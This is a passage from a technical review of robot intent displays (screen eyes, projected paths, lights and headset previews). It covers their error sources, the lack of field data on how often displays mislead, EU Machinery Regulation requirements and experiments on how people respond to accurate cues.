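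For example, a lens with a focal length of 1,000 pixels would place a point that is 15 cm to the right and 1.5 m away 100 pixels from the centre of the image. If T is wrong by half a degree, the point shifts by about 9 pixels, or 13 mm at that distance, an error called misregistration. In a headset, T changes whenever the wearer moves, so the system has to keep measuring it. A fixed projector needs only one calibration unless someone bumps it.

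Where a projected path appears also depends on the surface it lands on. If the projector's light arrives at 45 degrees, a box 10 cm tall will shift the part of the line that falls on top of it by 10 cm. A line on the table shows which points the gripper will pass over but not how high it will be, so the line looks the same whether the gripper will clear a hand by 30 cm or hit it.

Designers often have to simplify a path before they show it. To explain a robot arm's planned movement in words, *CoRI* (2025) first splits the path where the arm will touch something or pause for more than two seconds. In *Hey Robot, Which Way Are You Going?* (2021), Hetherington, Croft and Van der Loos wanted a wheeled robot to project its route on the floor. The projected image was too small for a full-size path, and a scaled-down version confused people in pilot tests, so the robot projected a 30 cm arrow instead.

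In one mode, the arrow pointed toward the spot one metre ahead along the planned path. If the path swung around a box and returned to the centre line within that metre, the arrow pointed straight ahead and did not show the detour. Another version used flashing lights like a car's turn signals, which came on only when the direction to that spot was more than 20 degrees to one side, so gentler turns had no signal. The designers chose these omissions for clarity.

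### Where the display and the arm part ways

Every display lags behind the robot because measuring, computing and drawing all take time. The Sawyer publishes its gripper's position 100 times a second, so the newest reading can be up to 10 milliseconds old before drawing begins. This delay misplaces anything that marks the arm's current position and leaves an outdated line on the table after a change of plan, but it doesn't move a line that shows a fixed path.

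The robot may also not move exactly where the software sends it. Rethink Robotics warns that the Sawyer's head can stop as much as 0.12 radians, or about 7 degrees, from the requested angle. For a square 80 cm away, that is an error of nearly 10 cm sideways. The software can read the angle the head reached and redraw the eyes to compensate. Without this correction, an error that large will point the eyes at the edge of the square or beyond it.

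Arms have a similar problem, called tracking error, in which the measured movement differs from the commanded movement. *ISS Policy* (2025) treats the two as separate quantities. The gap can be larger on robots designed to be gentle. Every joint of the Baxter and the Sawyer contains a spring, which makes force easier to control but limits how quickly the arm can follow changes in its commanded position, according to NU MSR's *Introduction to Baxter and Sawyer*. The Sawyer publishes both sets of coordinates, so a display's designer has to choose between the commanded ones, which give slightly earlier notice, and the measured ones, which show where the arm actually is.

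The displayed route can still be correct after a safety stop, but an animation timed to the planned motion will keep running after the arm has stopped unless the safety system signals the display.

Replanning makes the displayed route wrong, and a longer lead time between the signal and the motion makes this more likely. If a scheduling program changes the target at random moments, once every two minutes on average, the chance of a change is 0.8% during a one-second lead and 5.7% over the lead and a six-second reach combined. A designer who lengthens the lead to give people more warning will also have to retract more signals, and the display can retract a signal only if the planner notifies it of the change.

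A robot's display may not be connected to its motion, because separate programs often control the two. Rethink Robotics notes that software controls the Sawyer's head separately from its arm. In the robot's task editor, a head movement is a separate step, and according to United Robotics Group's *Move Head Node*, this step keeps controlling the head after it finishes. If the next step sends the arm to the other side of the table and nobody has added a second head movement, the face may keep pointing in the old direction.

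Hetherington and colleagues' videos are an unusually clear example of this separation. To make the robot move identically each time, they first drove it by remote control while its navigation software planned a path. They then fed the recorded driving commands to the wheels and the recorded path to the arrow. The arrow therefore showed a path that was not steering the robot, and it matched the robot's motion only as far as the human driver had followed the planned route. This was a sensible way to make videos for an online survey, but viewers could not see that the arrow and wheels were using separate recordings. *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action* accordingly advises designers to keep a robot's gaze coupled to its actual action plans.

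### An error budget for a moving arm

An error budget adds up these errors for one hypothetical arrangement, in which a projector 1.5 m from the table draws the planned path and a bright spot marking the gripper's current position. The arm moves at either 10 cm per second, about the average for a Sawyer reaching 60 cm in six seconds, or 50 cm per second. The age of the position data comes from Rethink's documentation, and the other inputs are assumptions.

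| Source of error | Size | Arm at 10 cm/s | Arm at 50 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the position data | 10 ms | 1 mm | 5 mm |
| Computing and sending the image | 50 ms | 5 mm | 25 mm |
| Two projector frames, at 60 frames a second | 33 ms | 3 mm | 17 mm |
| Misaligned projector | half a degree | 13 mm | 13 mm |
| Total, if every error points the same way | | 22 mm | 60 mm |

The delays shift the spot backward along the line, which matters to someone timing a movement around the arm. Faster electronics would reduce this error, but they wouldn't correct the misaligned projector, which can shift the whole line sideways, toward or away from a resting hand, by the same amount at any speed.

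Tracking error can partly cancel the delay. If the arm trails its commands by 40 milliseconds, a spot drawn from the commanded position will be 53 milliseconds behind the arm instead of 93. At the faster speed, that cuts the delay error from 47 to 27 mm, and later removing the arm's lag would bring the error back to 47 mm.

Rare events cause much larger errors than these. If the spot follows the planned timing and a safety stop holds the arm for one second, the spot ends up 10 cm ahead of the gripper at the slower speed and 50 cm ahead at the faster one. If the arm replans and the projector keeps showing the old line for 0.3 seconds, the gripper can move 3 cm away from that line at the slower speed or 15 cm at the faster one. A laboratory that measures only uninterrupted movements would miss the largest errors.

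The arm's speed hardly affects the spatial error of a gaze cue. The head's aim can add up to 10 cm of error, and a viewer who misjudges the gaze direction by 5 degrees can add another 9 to 16 cm. With errors this large, gaze can distinguish the left side of the table from the right, but it is a poor guide to which of two neighbouring squares is safe. A projected path is far more precise as long as the robot's plan doesn't change, and this precision may encourage people to put their hands closer to the path.

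### Robots that never compute a whole path

The projector needs a complete path, and many newer robots don't produce one. They use a learned policy instead of a planner. The policy is a neural network trained to turn camera images and joint readings into movement commands. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that also takes an instruction in words.

These networks commonly produce a short series of commands called an action chunk. The model in *GeoPredict* (2025) produces 50 steps at a time, each a small change in the gripper's position and angle plus a setting for how far it opens. If the robot ran 25 steps a second, a chunk would last two seconds, a third of the time the Sawyer's reach takes. A projector couldn't draw the rest of the movement because the network wouldn't have generated the commands for it yet.

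Even the chunk may differ from what the robot does. *ISS Policy* executes only part of each predicted sequence before predicting a new one. *NestDex* (2026) describes a system that makes a new prediction at every step, so several overlapping chunks contain a command for the same moment, and the robot executes the average of those commands. This smooths the movement and lets the robot take new images into account, but the executed path doesn't match any single chunk.

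Suppose a box is in the arm's way. One chunk takes the gripper 10 cm to the left of it, and the next, predicted from a slightly later image, takes it 10 cm to the right. If a projector drew each chunk, the line would jump from side to side, while an equal average of the two would send the gripper straight at the box. Successive chunks normally differ by much less, but an accurate display would still have to draw the averaged commands, which become final only when the robot executes them.

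Another difficulty is that the same scene can lead to different movements, because the model that *GeoPredict* builds on starts from random noise and refines it into a chunk. *SteerUMI* shows this variation by drawing several of a policy's predicted paths in a headset. It is meant to help people record new training examples close to what the policy already does, but a bystander could also use the spread of the paths to estimate how predictable the robot's movement is. The headset can't show which path the robot will take, or whether it will take any of them once new images arrive.

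A display can show a classical planner's full path, but it becomes outdated when the planner occasionally changes that path. A learned policy plans only a short path at a time and keeps extending it, so a display of the whole reach has to rely on a forecast from the start.

### Forecasting the missing path

One solution is to make the robot generate a path first. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses one network to produce a path and another to turn it into commands. A projector could draw the path before the arm moves. Because the path also helps produce the movement, this display could be causally faithful. The commands could still deviate from the path, and someone would have to measure by how much. The first network also takes a legibility setting, from ambiguous to highly legible, so an operator could make the same robot's movements easy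 or hard to read.

Other systems predict what will happen in order to improve the robot's own performance. *GeoPredict* adds internal predictions of how the robot and the scene will move, because a policy that only reacts to the current image does poorly when a task requires anticipation. *ζ₀* (2026) uses a network for humanoids that predicts the coming scene and the robot's body motion, then acts on both the prediction and current images. A display of that prediction would show something that influences the action, but the current images would influence it too.

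*ζ₀* also points out that two forecast errors of the same size can affect behaviour differently. If the forecast puts a cup's handle 2 cm too far to one side, the robot might reach around the cup differently, while a 2 cm error in the wall behind it would change nothing. *ζ₀* therefore trains its predictor partly on whether the forecast leads to the same action as the real future would. For someone standing beside the robot, this is a better standard than how closely the predicted image resembles what the camera later sees.

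*FutureRTC* (2026) forecasts over a much shorter period. A robot keeps moving while its network computes the next chunk of actions, so a chunk based on the latest image is out of date when it begins. *FutureRTC* predicts what the camera and joint sensors will register when the new chunk starts, and computes the chunk from that prediction. This reduces one source of delay, but the forecast extends only to the start of the next chunk, so it is of little use to a person planning a whole reach.

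Some policies learn to anticipate the robot's movements without producing anything a person could look at. In *Learning Foresight without Explicit Trajectories for 3D Diffusion Policies*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use future gripper positions to train a network, but only a compact internal code remains when the robot runs, so there is no path to project. Success on five real-robot tasks rose from 49% to 72%.

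*AdaPolicy* (2026) trains a network to predict the chunk after the next one, then drops that extra prediction when the robot runs. The paper reports that future object positions became easier to read from the network's internal state. A display could use these positions, but it would need an additional program to decode them, and that program could be wrong even when the policy was working perfectly.

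A display designer needs to know how many centimetres separate the forecast from the gripper's later position. To find out, the designer would have to record each forecast and compare it with the measured position one, two and five seconds later. A success rate doesn't give this distance, because a robot can complete a task by a route that nobody predicted. The training error that *FutureRTC* uses for its predicted images doesn't give it either, because that error measures the distance between internal codes, which doesn't convert directly to centimetres.

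Those measurements would limit how far ahead the line should extend. If the forecast direction is typically off by 5 degrees, the line will be 5 cm off after about 57 cm of travel. If a designer accepts no more error than that, the display could give almost six seconds of warning at 10 cm per second, but only a little over one second at 50 cm per second.

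## What reviews, field records and safety rules say about wrong displays

Nobody appears to have published a divergence rate for a cobot in everyday use. There is none in two reviews of robot signals, Amazon's studies of its warehouse robots, an analysis of severe robot injuries in the United States, or the manufacturers' documentation for the Baxter, the Sawyer and PAL Robotics' machines. A web search for accidents involving misleading cobot lights also found no cases. We can't tell much from these records about whether wrong displays are rare or common, because hardly anyone has tried to count them.

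### What the reviewers counted

The review by Pascher and colleagues covers the most displays, so it is the most likely place to find a measure of accuracy. The reviewers searched three databases for papers that mentioned a robot, cobot or drone together with a form of "intent" or "intend", then filtered the results for terms about communication and motion, which left 822 papers. They excluded 706 after reading the abstracts, read the other 116 in full and kept 48. They then added 29 papers from reference lists, for a total of 77.

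For each signal, they recorded its purpose, the kind of robot, the information conveyed, the recipient, the setting, where the signal appeared and its form in space and time. No category covers whether the signal was right, so a reader can learn that a robot projected an arrow on the floor but not how often the robot went where the arrow pointed.

A researcher could use these categories to decide how to measure accuracy. Of the 172 signals, 74 mark an exact position, so a researcher could measure their error in centimetres. Another 31 show a direction, so degrees would suit them better. The other 67 are words, symbols, lights or sounds with no fixed place in the scene, and a researcher could probably only score them as right or wrong. Of the same 172 signals, 89 appear briefly and could be scored once each, while the 83 that stay on throughout a task would need a count per second.

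Observers, who supervise the robot, appear in 47 of the 77 papers. Coworkers, who do a separate task in the same workspace, appear in only six. The worker who reaches for a part beside the yellow square is a coworker in this sense, so the papers provide little evidence about one of the people a false cue is most likely to hurt.

Riener, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Communication*, reviewed only research on lights and narrowed 3,388 records from four databases to ten studies. They coded the robot's operating state and the colour, pattern and frequency of its light, but again not whether the light was correct. To qualify, a study needed at least eight participants and a finding about how lights improved people's understanding of the robot. The second requirement might have excluded studies in which the lights misled people.

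The review also shows that it can be hard to say whether a light is wrong, because the same colour is used for different states. Red appeared in all three studies of blocked robots, all three of robots with an error and all three of robots that were not open to interaction. Suppose a red light starts blinking just before an arm moves. The designer means "keep away", but a worker takes it for a fault, assumes that the arm has stopped and reaches in. Whether the light matched the robot's plan depends on which of these two meanings is used. Anyone counting errors would first have to write down what each light means and then check that the workers agree.

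Newer work has not filled the gap. In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) build on Pascher and colleagues' categories and sort design choices by what a machine communicates, when and how. They recommend showing uncertainty when it matters to a decision, which could help people discount a doubtful signal. But a designer could make all three kinds of choice and still produce a display that is always wrong.

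### Displays that are right by construction

In many experiments the researchers control both the display and the robot, so the two can disagree only by design or by mistake. Neither review counts how many of its systems worked this way. Pascher and colleagues found no one in the role of operator, and suggest this is because people did not drive these robots by hand. However, their roles cover only people who receive the signal, so they leave out an experimenter who controls the robot unseen. In one of the 77 papers, a study of floor arrows, Hetherington, Croft and Van der Loos replayed driving commands.

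In the Wizard of Oz method, a person, often out of sight, operates the robot live. Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* with a wheeled robot at the Deutsches Museum in Munich. One experimenter steered the robot and triggered its signals from a handheld controller. To signal a left turn, either the robot swept a yellow light along an LED strip, or a small humanoid riding on top turned its head, pointed and said "Turning left." The announcement was correct as long as the experimenter followed the script.

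The same researchers showed videos of the robot to people online. Across the online and museum settings, 77% of answers identified the humanoid's signal as a turn announcement, but only 33% did so for the light. For all the messages tested, an average of 65% of answers were correct online, compared with 35% in the museum.

So researchers have measured how often people misread a true signal, but not how often a working robot gives a false one. As a rough calculation, suppose the yellow light were right 95% of the time, about as often as the eyes in Berlin, and a third of people understood it. People would then form a correct expectation from the light in about 31% of encounters, and making the light always right would add less than two percentage points. Clearer signals would therefore help newcomers far more than more accurate ones. A trained worker who always understands the light would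 be misled only by the robot's own errors.

Scripting keeps software faults out of an experiment, so researchers can't use scripted experiments to measure how often those faults occur. To measure that, they have to let the robot choose its own movements and generate its own display, and log both.

### Robots at work in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's field studies come closer to everyday use. Fraune and Knepper held a focus group, and one of them worked a shift moving carts. They also ran three studies in which workers spent time around cart-carrying robots or acted out encounters with them.

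In one of these studies, 16 people walked around a robot that used LED strips as turn signals. Participants commented on the robot's motion four times as often as on any other feature except the lights, which the researchers kept asking about. Some did not realise that the LEDs worked like a car's indicators, and one suggested adding "a real turn signal". Lights that ship with a product are not necessarily easier to read. *How can simple lights be used in low DOF factory robots*, by Bacula, Mercer and colleagues, reports that every new set of lights outperformed the factory default.

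Another participant saw the Amazon robot stop for no apparent reason, took this as a sign of good brakes, and added that it could probably stop for a person. Fraune and Knepper point out that the participant did not yet know whether the robot could detect people.

Unexpected stops were a known problem with these robots. The warehouses were full of lights, moving people and shiny floors, which the robots sometimes mistook for objects, causing their safety systems to slow or stop them. If a turn signal is on during such a stop, it indicates a turn that the robot is no longer making. Fraune and Knepper do not report how often this happened.

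During early tests of Proteus, one of the cart-carrying robots, two chaperones stayed near each unit to stop it if it did something unexpected. A log of their interventions, matched with what the robot's lights showed at the time, would have given a first estimate of how often the lights diverged from what the robot did.

Some of the displays workers asked for would be easier to check than others. One worker wanted a sign on the back of Proteus with the number of the chute it was heading for, such as 1207. Anyone could compare that number with the chute where the robot ended up. A turn signal is harder to check, because someone has to decide how sharp a bend counts as a turn. Many workers wanted the robot to show that it had detected them, perhaps with a beep or its eyes. That signal would need the most careful testing, since a person who wrongly believes the robot has detected them may step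 in front of it.

Fraune and Knepper conclude that motion matters most to workers, but their evidence comes from small groups, and a single researcher coded the comments. The comments show what people pay attention to, not that motion indicates what the robot will do more accurately than lights. If workers do watch the motion first, a wrong light should mislead fewer of them in an open aisle. At a blind corner, workers can't see the robot move, and they worried about noticing robots too late there.

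Some logistics vehicles already carry a light for blind corners. The Technical University of Munich's *robolingo an interaction kit for robots in intralogistics* describes a "blue spot" that shines on the floor ahead of a vehicle before it comes out from behind an obstacle. The spot conveys little more than that a vehicle is coming, so it can hardly mislead anyone except by failing to light up, but it also doesn't show which way the vehicle will turn.

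### What accident records leave out

Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, analysed severe-injury reports from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration and found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, with 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mostly fractures of the legs and feet. These totals don't show whether the robots had displays or whether any display was wrong.

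Data on robot injuries are limited. In 2019 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health noted that these injuries had no standard classification code and that injury data systems lacked detailed information on how such incidents happened, according to Claims Journal's *NIOSH* (2019). Investigators in Washington State look for cases by searching the state's injury data for keywords and reading reports from field inspectors, as CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* explains. An accident caused by a false light would be recognisable as such only if the records mentioned the light. A close reading of individual accident descriptions might still find a case.

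Even perfect injury records would be a poor measure of how often displays are wrong. An arm working at the pace of the Berlin Sawyer makes about 2,600 movements in an eight-hour shift. If one cue in a thousand were false, the arm would give two or three false cues a shift, or about 650 in a year of 250 shifts. Nearly all of them could pass without injury, because no hand was in the way, or because the arm stopped in time or touched someone only lightly.

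Near misses would be more informative. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the European Commission to consider serious "close calls" as well as accidents when it decides which categories of machinery need special assessment procedures. A record of a close call would help here only if it included what the display was showing.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

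The Machinery Regulation also contains a rule about intent displays, although it never uses that term. It replaces the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Section 1.1.6 of its Annex III lists ergonomic principles meant to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. Point (g) requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt certain machines so that they communicate their planned actions to operators comprehensibly, for example what the machine "is going to do and why".

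The rule covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate at varying levels of autonomy, so it does not cover a cobot that repeats a fixed program. The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the rule covers a robot whose neural network stops learning before it leaves the factory. Many robots that run on learned policies could be of this kind.

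The rule also limits who must receive the information. The regulation defines operators as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. It has a separate term, "exposed person", for anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone, and point (g) does not mention exposed persons. A manufacturer could apparently comply by informing the person who runs the robot, without informing a coworker across the table.

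Point (g) requires the communication to be comprehensible but does not mention accuracy. Some accuracy is surely implied, because a machine that always announces the wrong movement is not communicating its planned actions. But the text sets no maximum error rate or tolerance in centimetres, and it specifies no test. The phrase "planned actions" suggests that the communication must match the robot's plan, not necessarily what the robot then does. On that reading, a projected line that correctly showed the current plan would comply even if the robot changed course a second later.

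The words "and why" set a stricter requirement, because to give the real reason for a movement, a display has to be connected to whatever produced it. That is close to causal faithfulness. An invented reason could be just as comprehensible, and an operator could not easily tell the difference.

More general parts of the regulation, which are not limited to self-evolving machines, may do more than point (g) to make displays accurate. Manufacturers must assess risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and must ensure that faults in the control system do not create hazardous situations. If people predictably put their hands where a projected path shows free space, a false path is arguably a hazard that the manufacturer must address. But a manufacturer might conclude in its risk assessment that the arm's force limits already make a false path harmless.

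The regulation also requires that warning devices be unambiguous and easy to perceive, and that the operator be able to check at any time that they work. Pressing a test button can show that a lamp lights up, but not that it will light up at the right moment.

The law requires a signal of intent in one situation, when the operator cannot make sure that the danger zones are empty and the control system cannot block a start while someone is inside. The machine must give a warning by sound or light before it starts, early enough for people to leave or prevent the start. This rule covers lead time, which point (g) does not. It applies when a machine starts up, so it would not normally govern each reach of an arm that is already running.

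### Why displays escape the strictest tests

European Union rules require manufacturers to first design hazards out as far as possible, then add protective measures, and only then inform users about the risks that remain. An intent display is mainly information, so a manufacturer can't use it to excuse a hazard that a better design or a sensor could have removed.

A display could still count as a safety function if the manufacturer relied on it to keep people safe. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The classification matters because the rules for protective equipment are much stricter. If a component of a protective device such as a light curtain fails, the moving parts must stop or be unable to start. If the projector that draws an arm's path only provides information, no similar rule requires the arm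 to stop when the projector goes dark or shows an old line.

Safety functions can also leave better records. In self-evolving machines, software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. If a display were part of such a system, the data might be enough to calculate a divergence rate. However, the data may be used only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the public might never see that rate.

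Robot standards seem to put displays in a similar position. EU-OSHA describes arrangements that protect people from collaborative arms by keeping the arm at a distance or limiting its force. Schreiter and colleagues criticize ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, and ANSI/ITSDF B56.5, a US standard for driverless industrial vehicles, for giving little guidance on how to turn essential information into signals that people can read. Neither EU-OSHA nor Schreiter and colleagues identify an intent display as a safety function under these standards.

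It makes sense to rely on distance and force instead of displays, because a sensor that stops the arm works even if the worker is looking the other way, and a force limit works even if the worker has misread every signal. This approach also helps explain why nobody has published a divergence rate, since a manufacturer has to show that the arm stops when it should but has much less reason to show that the eyes on the screen pointed to the right square.

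A manufacturer that wanted people to rely on a display could apply the rule for protective devices to it. The software would let the arm move only after confirming that the displayed target matched the planner's, and would stop the arm if the two later differed. It would log each stop, and dividing the number of stops by the number of attempted movements would give the rate at which the display failed to match the plan. To measure how often the display failed to match what the arm did, the manufacturer would also have to record where the arm went.

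## Experiments with accurate displays

A wrong display can mislead only people who use it, so its danger depends partly on how closely people follow accurate ones. Researchers measure this by giving people an accurate signal and comparing their behaviour with that of people who get a different signal or none.

### Looking at the handover point

Moon, Zheng and colleagues (2014), in *Meet Me where I'm Gazing*, tested whether a robot's gaze helps people take an object from it. They first filmed 12 people passing water bottles to each other. In 68% of the 120 handovers, the giver looked at the place where the bottle would change hands. In another 13%, the giver looked there and then up at the receiver's face.

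The researchers programmed both patterns into a PR2, a two-armed robot whose head can turn and tilt. In a third condition, the head stayed pointed at the floor. At a university event, 102 visitors each took two bottles from the robot, which used a different gaze pattern each time, and sensors at the table's edge recorded when each person's hand crossed it. The analysis covers 96 of the visitors and uses only their first handover because people tended to reach sooner the second time.

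When the robot looked at the floor, people reached 2.54 seconds after it picked up the bottle. When it looked at the handover point, they reached after 1.91 seconds. The 0.63-second difference is nearly one standard deviation, which is a large effect. When the robot looked at the handover point and then at the person's face, they reached after 2.26 seconds, which was not significantly different from either of the other times.

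The arm took 2.02 seconds to arrive, so the typical person in the fastest group was reaching toward it while it was still moving. Moon and colleagues point out that reaching this early isn't always desirable. Someone who grabs a bottle before the gripper is ready to release it may pull hard and drop it.

The handover point was the same every time, so the experiment can't show whether people used the robot's gaze to work out where to reach or only treated the head movement as a signal to start. In later handover tests, people reached even earlier when the robot looked at their face throughout, which gave them no information about the location. That suggests the gaze was at least partly a starting signal. If so, a robot that looked at the wrong spot might make people reach sooner without drawing their hands to that spot.

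Some people may not notice the robot's gaze. *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers* notes that handovers draw attention to the robot's hand and away from its eyes. Twelve of Moon and colleagues' participants commented that they noticed no difference between the conditions. The researchers also suspect that gaze matters less to people who are practiced with the robot, as a factory worker would be.

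### Gaze compared with the arm's own movement

A gaze cue competes with the movement of the arm, which people can also read. Lúčny and colleagues compared the two signals in the experiment with the small humanoid NICO, where 28 students guessed the end point of reaches that stopped early. The students answered fastest when the robot only turned its head. Everyone did the head-only trials first, so practice can't explain the speed.

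The head alone was a more accurate guide than the arm at 60% of the distance but a less accurate one at 80%. The head and arm together were more accurate than either alone at both points. People who watched only the arm tended to guess too far to one side, and the head's direction reduced that error.

Gaze is therefore most useful early in a reach, before the arm's movement makes the target clear. People are also most vulnerable to a false gaze cue at that stage, because they have little else to check it against.

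*Multimodal Interaction and Intention Communication for Industrial Robots* (2025) reports a similar benefit for a robot with a small humanoid "driver" on top. When the humanoid combined gaze with spoken instructions, people located goal points faster and looked at the humanoid more than when it only spoke. People were no more efficient when a language model wrote the robot's responses than when the responses followed a fixed script.

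### What drawn eyes add

*The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI* compared four designs for a cobot's screen eyes on a computer monitor, with no robot present. Each of 39 participants saw one design: photographed human eyes, a pair of arrows, or one of two simplified robot eyes called "cross" and "pixel". The eyes or arrows turned to one side, and 420 milliseconds later a letter appeared at one of eight positions, which participants identified by pressing a key.

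The cue pointed to the correct position in 240 of 304 trials. People took 688 milliseconds to respond when it was right and 830 when it was wrong, and the pattern held for all four designs. An arm moving at 50 cm per second travels about 7 cm in those extra 142 milliseconds. Nobody had told the participants that some cues would be wrong. The experiment had no neutral cue, so it can't separate the time saved by correct cues from the time lost to wrong ones.

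The effect of design was less certain. Responses were on average 101 milliseconds faster with the cross eyes than with the human eyes, and 54 milliseconds faster with the pixel eyes. The paper reports no significant advantage of either over arrows. The robot eyes also gave faster responses when they pointed the wrong way. This is odd if they pull attention automatically, because a stronger pull should slow responses to a wrong cue. With only about ten people per design, some of these differences may not replicate.

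Eyes can also make people slower. In *The robot eyes don't have it* (Pilacinski, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), 38 people in virtual reality took tools from a simulated Baxter robot with its screen eyes switched on or off. The eyes raised reported trust by 0.07 points on a five-point scale but lengthened the task, mainly when the robot stood out of reach. Both effects were statistically significant but small, accounting for about 0.3% of the variation in trust and 3.4% in task time.

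Pilacinski and colleagues conclude that people seem to work better with robots that have no eyes. But the eyes in their simulation followed the robot's moving hand, which participants could already see. The robot used its left or right arm at random, so a glance at the chosen arm before it moved would have given participants new information. Eyes that turn only as the arm moves are closer to decoration than to an intent display. The result is a reason for caution about adding a face that gives no advance information, but it provides little evidence about eyes that move before the arm does, as they did in the Berlin experiments.

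### Arrows and lights

Hetherington and colleagues used their films of a wheeled robot to compare projected arrows with flashing lights in an online survey of 229 people. The robot drove around an obstacle to a junction, paused for five seconds and then either turned or went straight. Everyone saw the robot without a signal and then with arrows or flashing lights in three modes, which showed the next stretch of the path, the next destination, or both in turn.

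Participants rated statements such as "The robot moved as I expected" on a five-point scale. When the robot turned, the projected arrows scored 0.9 points higher than no signal, and the lights 0.7 points higher. When it went straight on, the arrows scored a full point higher than no signal, but the lights scored only slightly higher. That isn't surprising, because the lights worked like a car's indicators, so when the robot went straight on they stayed off and looked much like no signal.

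The best mode depended on the device. Arrows scored highest when they showed the immediate path, but for a turn, lights did better when they signalled the destination. A pair of lights can do little more than indicate left or right, whereas an arrow can point at any angle. *Mirror Skin* (2025), which presents a display showing where a robot will touch someone, similarly argues that light cues can carry only limited meaning and would need a complex code to convey a location on the body.

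The people who gave these ratings never had to get out of the robot's way, and the five-second pause gave them much more time to interpret the signal than they would have in a corridor. In Schreiter and colleagues' experiment, museum visitors who met the robot in person understood its signals less often than people who watched it online.

### Previews in a headset

Headsets can show a robot's whole planned movement before it starts. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, asked 32 people to judge whether a Baxter's arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 motions in three ways:

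- With a Microsoft HoloLens headset, they saw blue copies of the arm along its planned path, drawn over the real table.
- On a monitor, they saw the same copies in a 3D model of the scene, which they could rotate with a mouse and keyboard.
- With no display, they watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

People judged 76% of the motions correctly with the headset, 66% with the monitor and 60% with no display. The headset was significantly better than both alternatives, but the monitor was not significantly better than no display.

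Accuracy can be misleading if someone answers "collision" too readily, so the researchers also calculated d′, a measure of how well people can tell the two kinds of motion apart regardless of which answer they favour. d′ was 1.79 with the headset, 0.94 with the monitor and 0.82 with no display. Someone who favoured neither answer would get those scores by being right about 81%, 68% and 66% of the time.

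Judgments took 11.95 seconds with the headset and 19.39 seconds with the monitor. Rosen and colleagues call this a 62% decrease, but judgments took 38% less time with the headset, or 62% more time with the monitor.

The comparison with no display is less reliable. The condition without a display always came first, so people had more practice by the time they used the headset. It also required them to stop a moving arm in time, while the arm stayed still in the other two conditions.

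Even when the headset showed them the robot's plan, people misjudged about a quarter of the motions. Some said the blue virtual arm did not line up perfectly with the real one. The headset also had a narrow field of view and drew the virtual arm over real blocks that should have hidden it.

In 2018, Walker, Hedayati and colleagues tested headset previews with a robot that did move. Wei (2019) recounts in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality* that 60 people strung beads for eight minutes at workstations they shared with a small drone. When the drone came to their station, they had to move at least two metres away and wait for it to leave. Someone who knew where the drone was going next could plan around these interruptions.

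Everyone wore a HoloLens, and each of five groups saw something different. VRROOM's *AR Makes Robots Better Co-Workers*, a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes three of the designs. One drew the planned route, with timers for when the drone would reach and leave each stop. Another sent an arrow along the route ahead of the drone. The third covered the drone with a giant eyeball that looked toward the drone's destination. A fourth group saw a radar-like map of the drone's position, and the fifth saw no graphics.

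The route, arrow and eyeball groups worked significantly more efficiently than the group without graphics, although neither Wei nor VRROOM gives the size of the gain. Wei does not list the map among the designs that helped, probably because it showed the drone's present position, while the other three showed something about what it would do next. The route with timers made the drone's intentions clearest.

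The designers had also tried drawing virtual walls around the drone's future path and a line on the floor beneath it. In pilot tests, the walls cluttered people's view and the line, like a path projected on a table, did not show height.

Phones may be a cheaper alternative to headsets. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes an Android app that shows a mobile robot's destination, route and safety zone over the phone's camera view. In a test, 58 participants scored an average of 86.5% on questions about where the robot would go and which areas would stay safe. More than 96% said the app improved their understanding of the robot's intentions. The university presents this as a significant improvement, but it doesn't mention a comparison group without the app, and some questions, such as those about obstacles, might be easy to answer without it.

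### Comparing the displays

The experiments used different tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the displays directly. They do suggest what each kind of display is good for.

| Display | Robot and people | Speed | Accuracy | What people reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head turned to the handover point (Moon and colleagues) | Real PR2, 96 people | Reached 0.63 s earlier than with the head down | Not measured | No significant preference |
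| Head turned to the target (Lúčny and colleagues) | Real NICO, 28 people | Faster than watching the arm | Best combined with the arm | Not measured |
| Eyes that follow the hand (Pilacinski and colleagues) | Virtual Baxter, 38 people | Slower than with no eyes | Not measured | Trust 0.07 points higher out of 5 |
| Floor arrows and flashing lights (Hetherington and colleagues) | Filmed mobile robot, 229 people | Not measured | Ratings of clarity only | Arrows 0.9 to 1 point above no signal; lights 0.7 when turning |
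| Headset preview of an arm (Rosen and colleagues) | Real Baxter, motionless during previews, 32 people | 38% less time than with a monitor | 76%, against 66% with a monitor and 60% with no display | Preferred by 30 of 32 |
| Headset preview of a drone's route (Wei) | Real drone, 60 people in five groups | More efficient work than with no graphics | Not measured | Clearest of the designs |

Gaze is quick to read but imprecise, while a headset preview shows more but takes longer to use. People needed 12 seconds to judge an arm's motion in the headset, twice as long as the Berlin Sawyer took to complete its reach. A preview like Rosen and colleagues' would suit a supervisor who checks a plan before letting the robot move. A worker beside a running arm needs something faster, although the drone experiment suggests that showing a simple route can be useful while the robot is moving.

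Only Pilacinski and colleagues used a trust questionnaire. The others asked about preference, comfort or clarity, which are related to trust but not the same. Someone can like a display and still not trust it enough to put a hand near the robot. These experiments therefore can't show which accurate display people trust most.

### Where ratings and performance part

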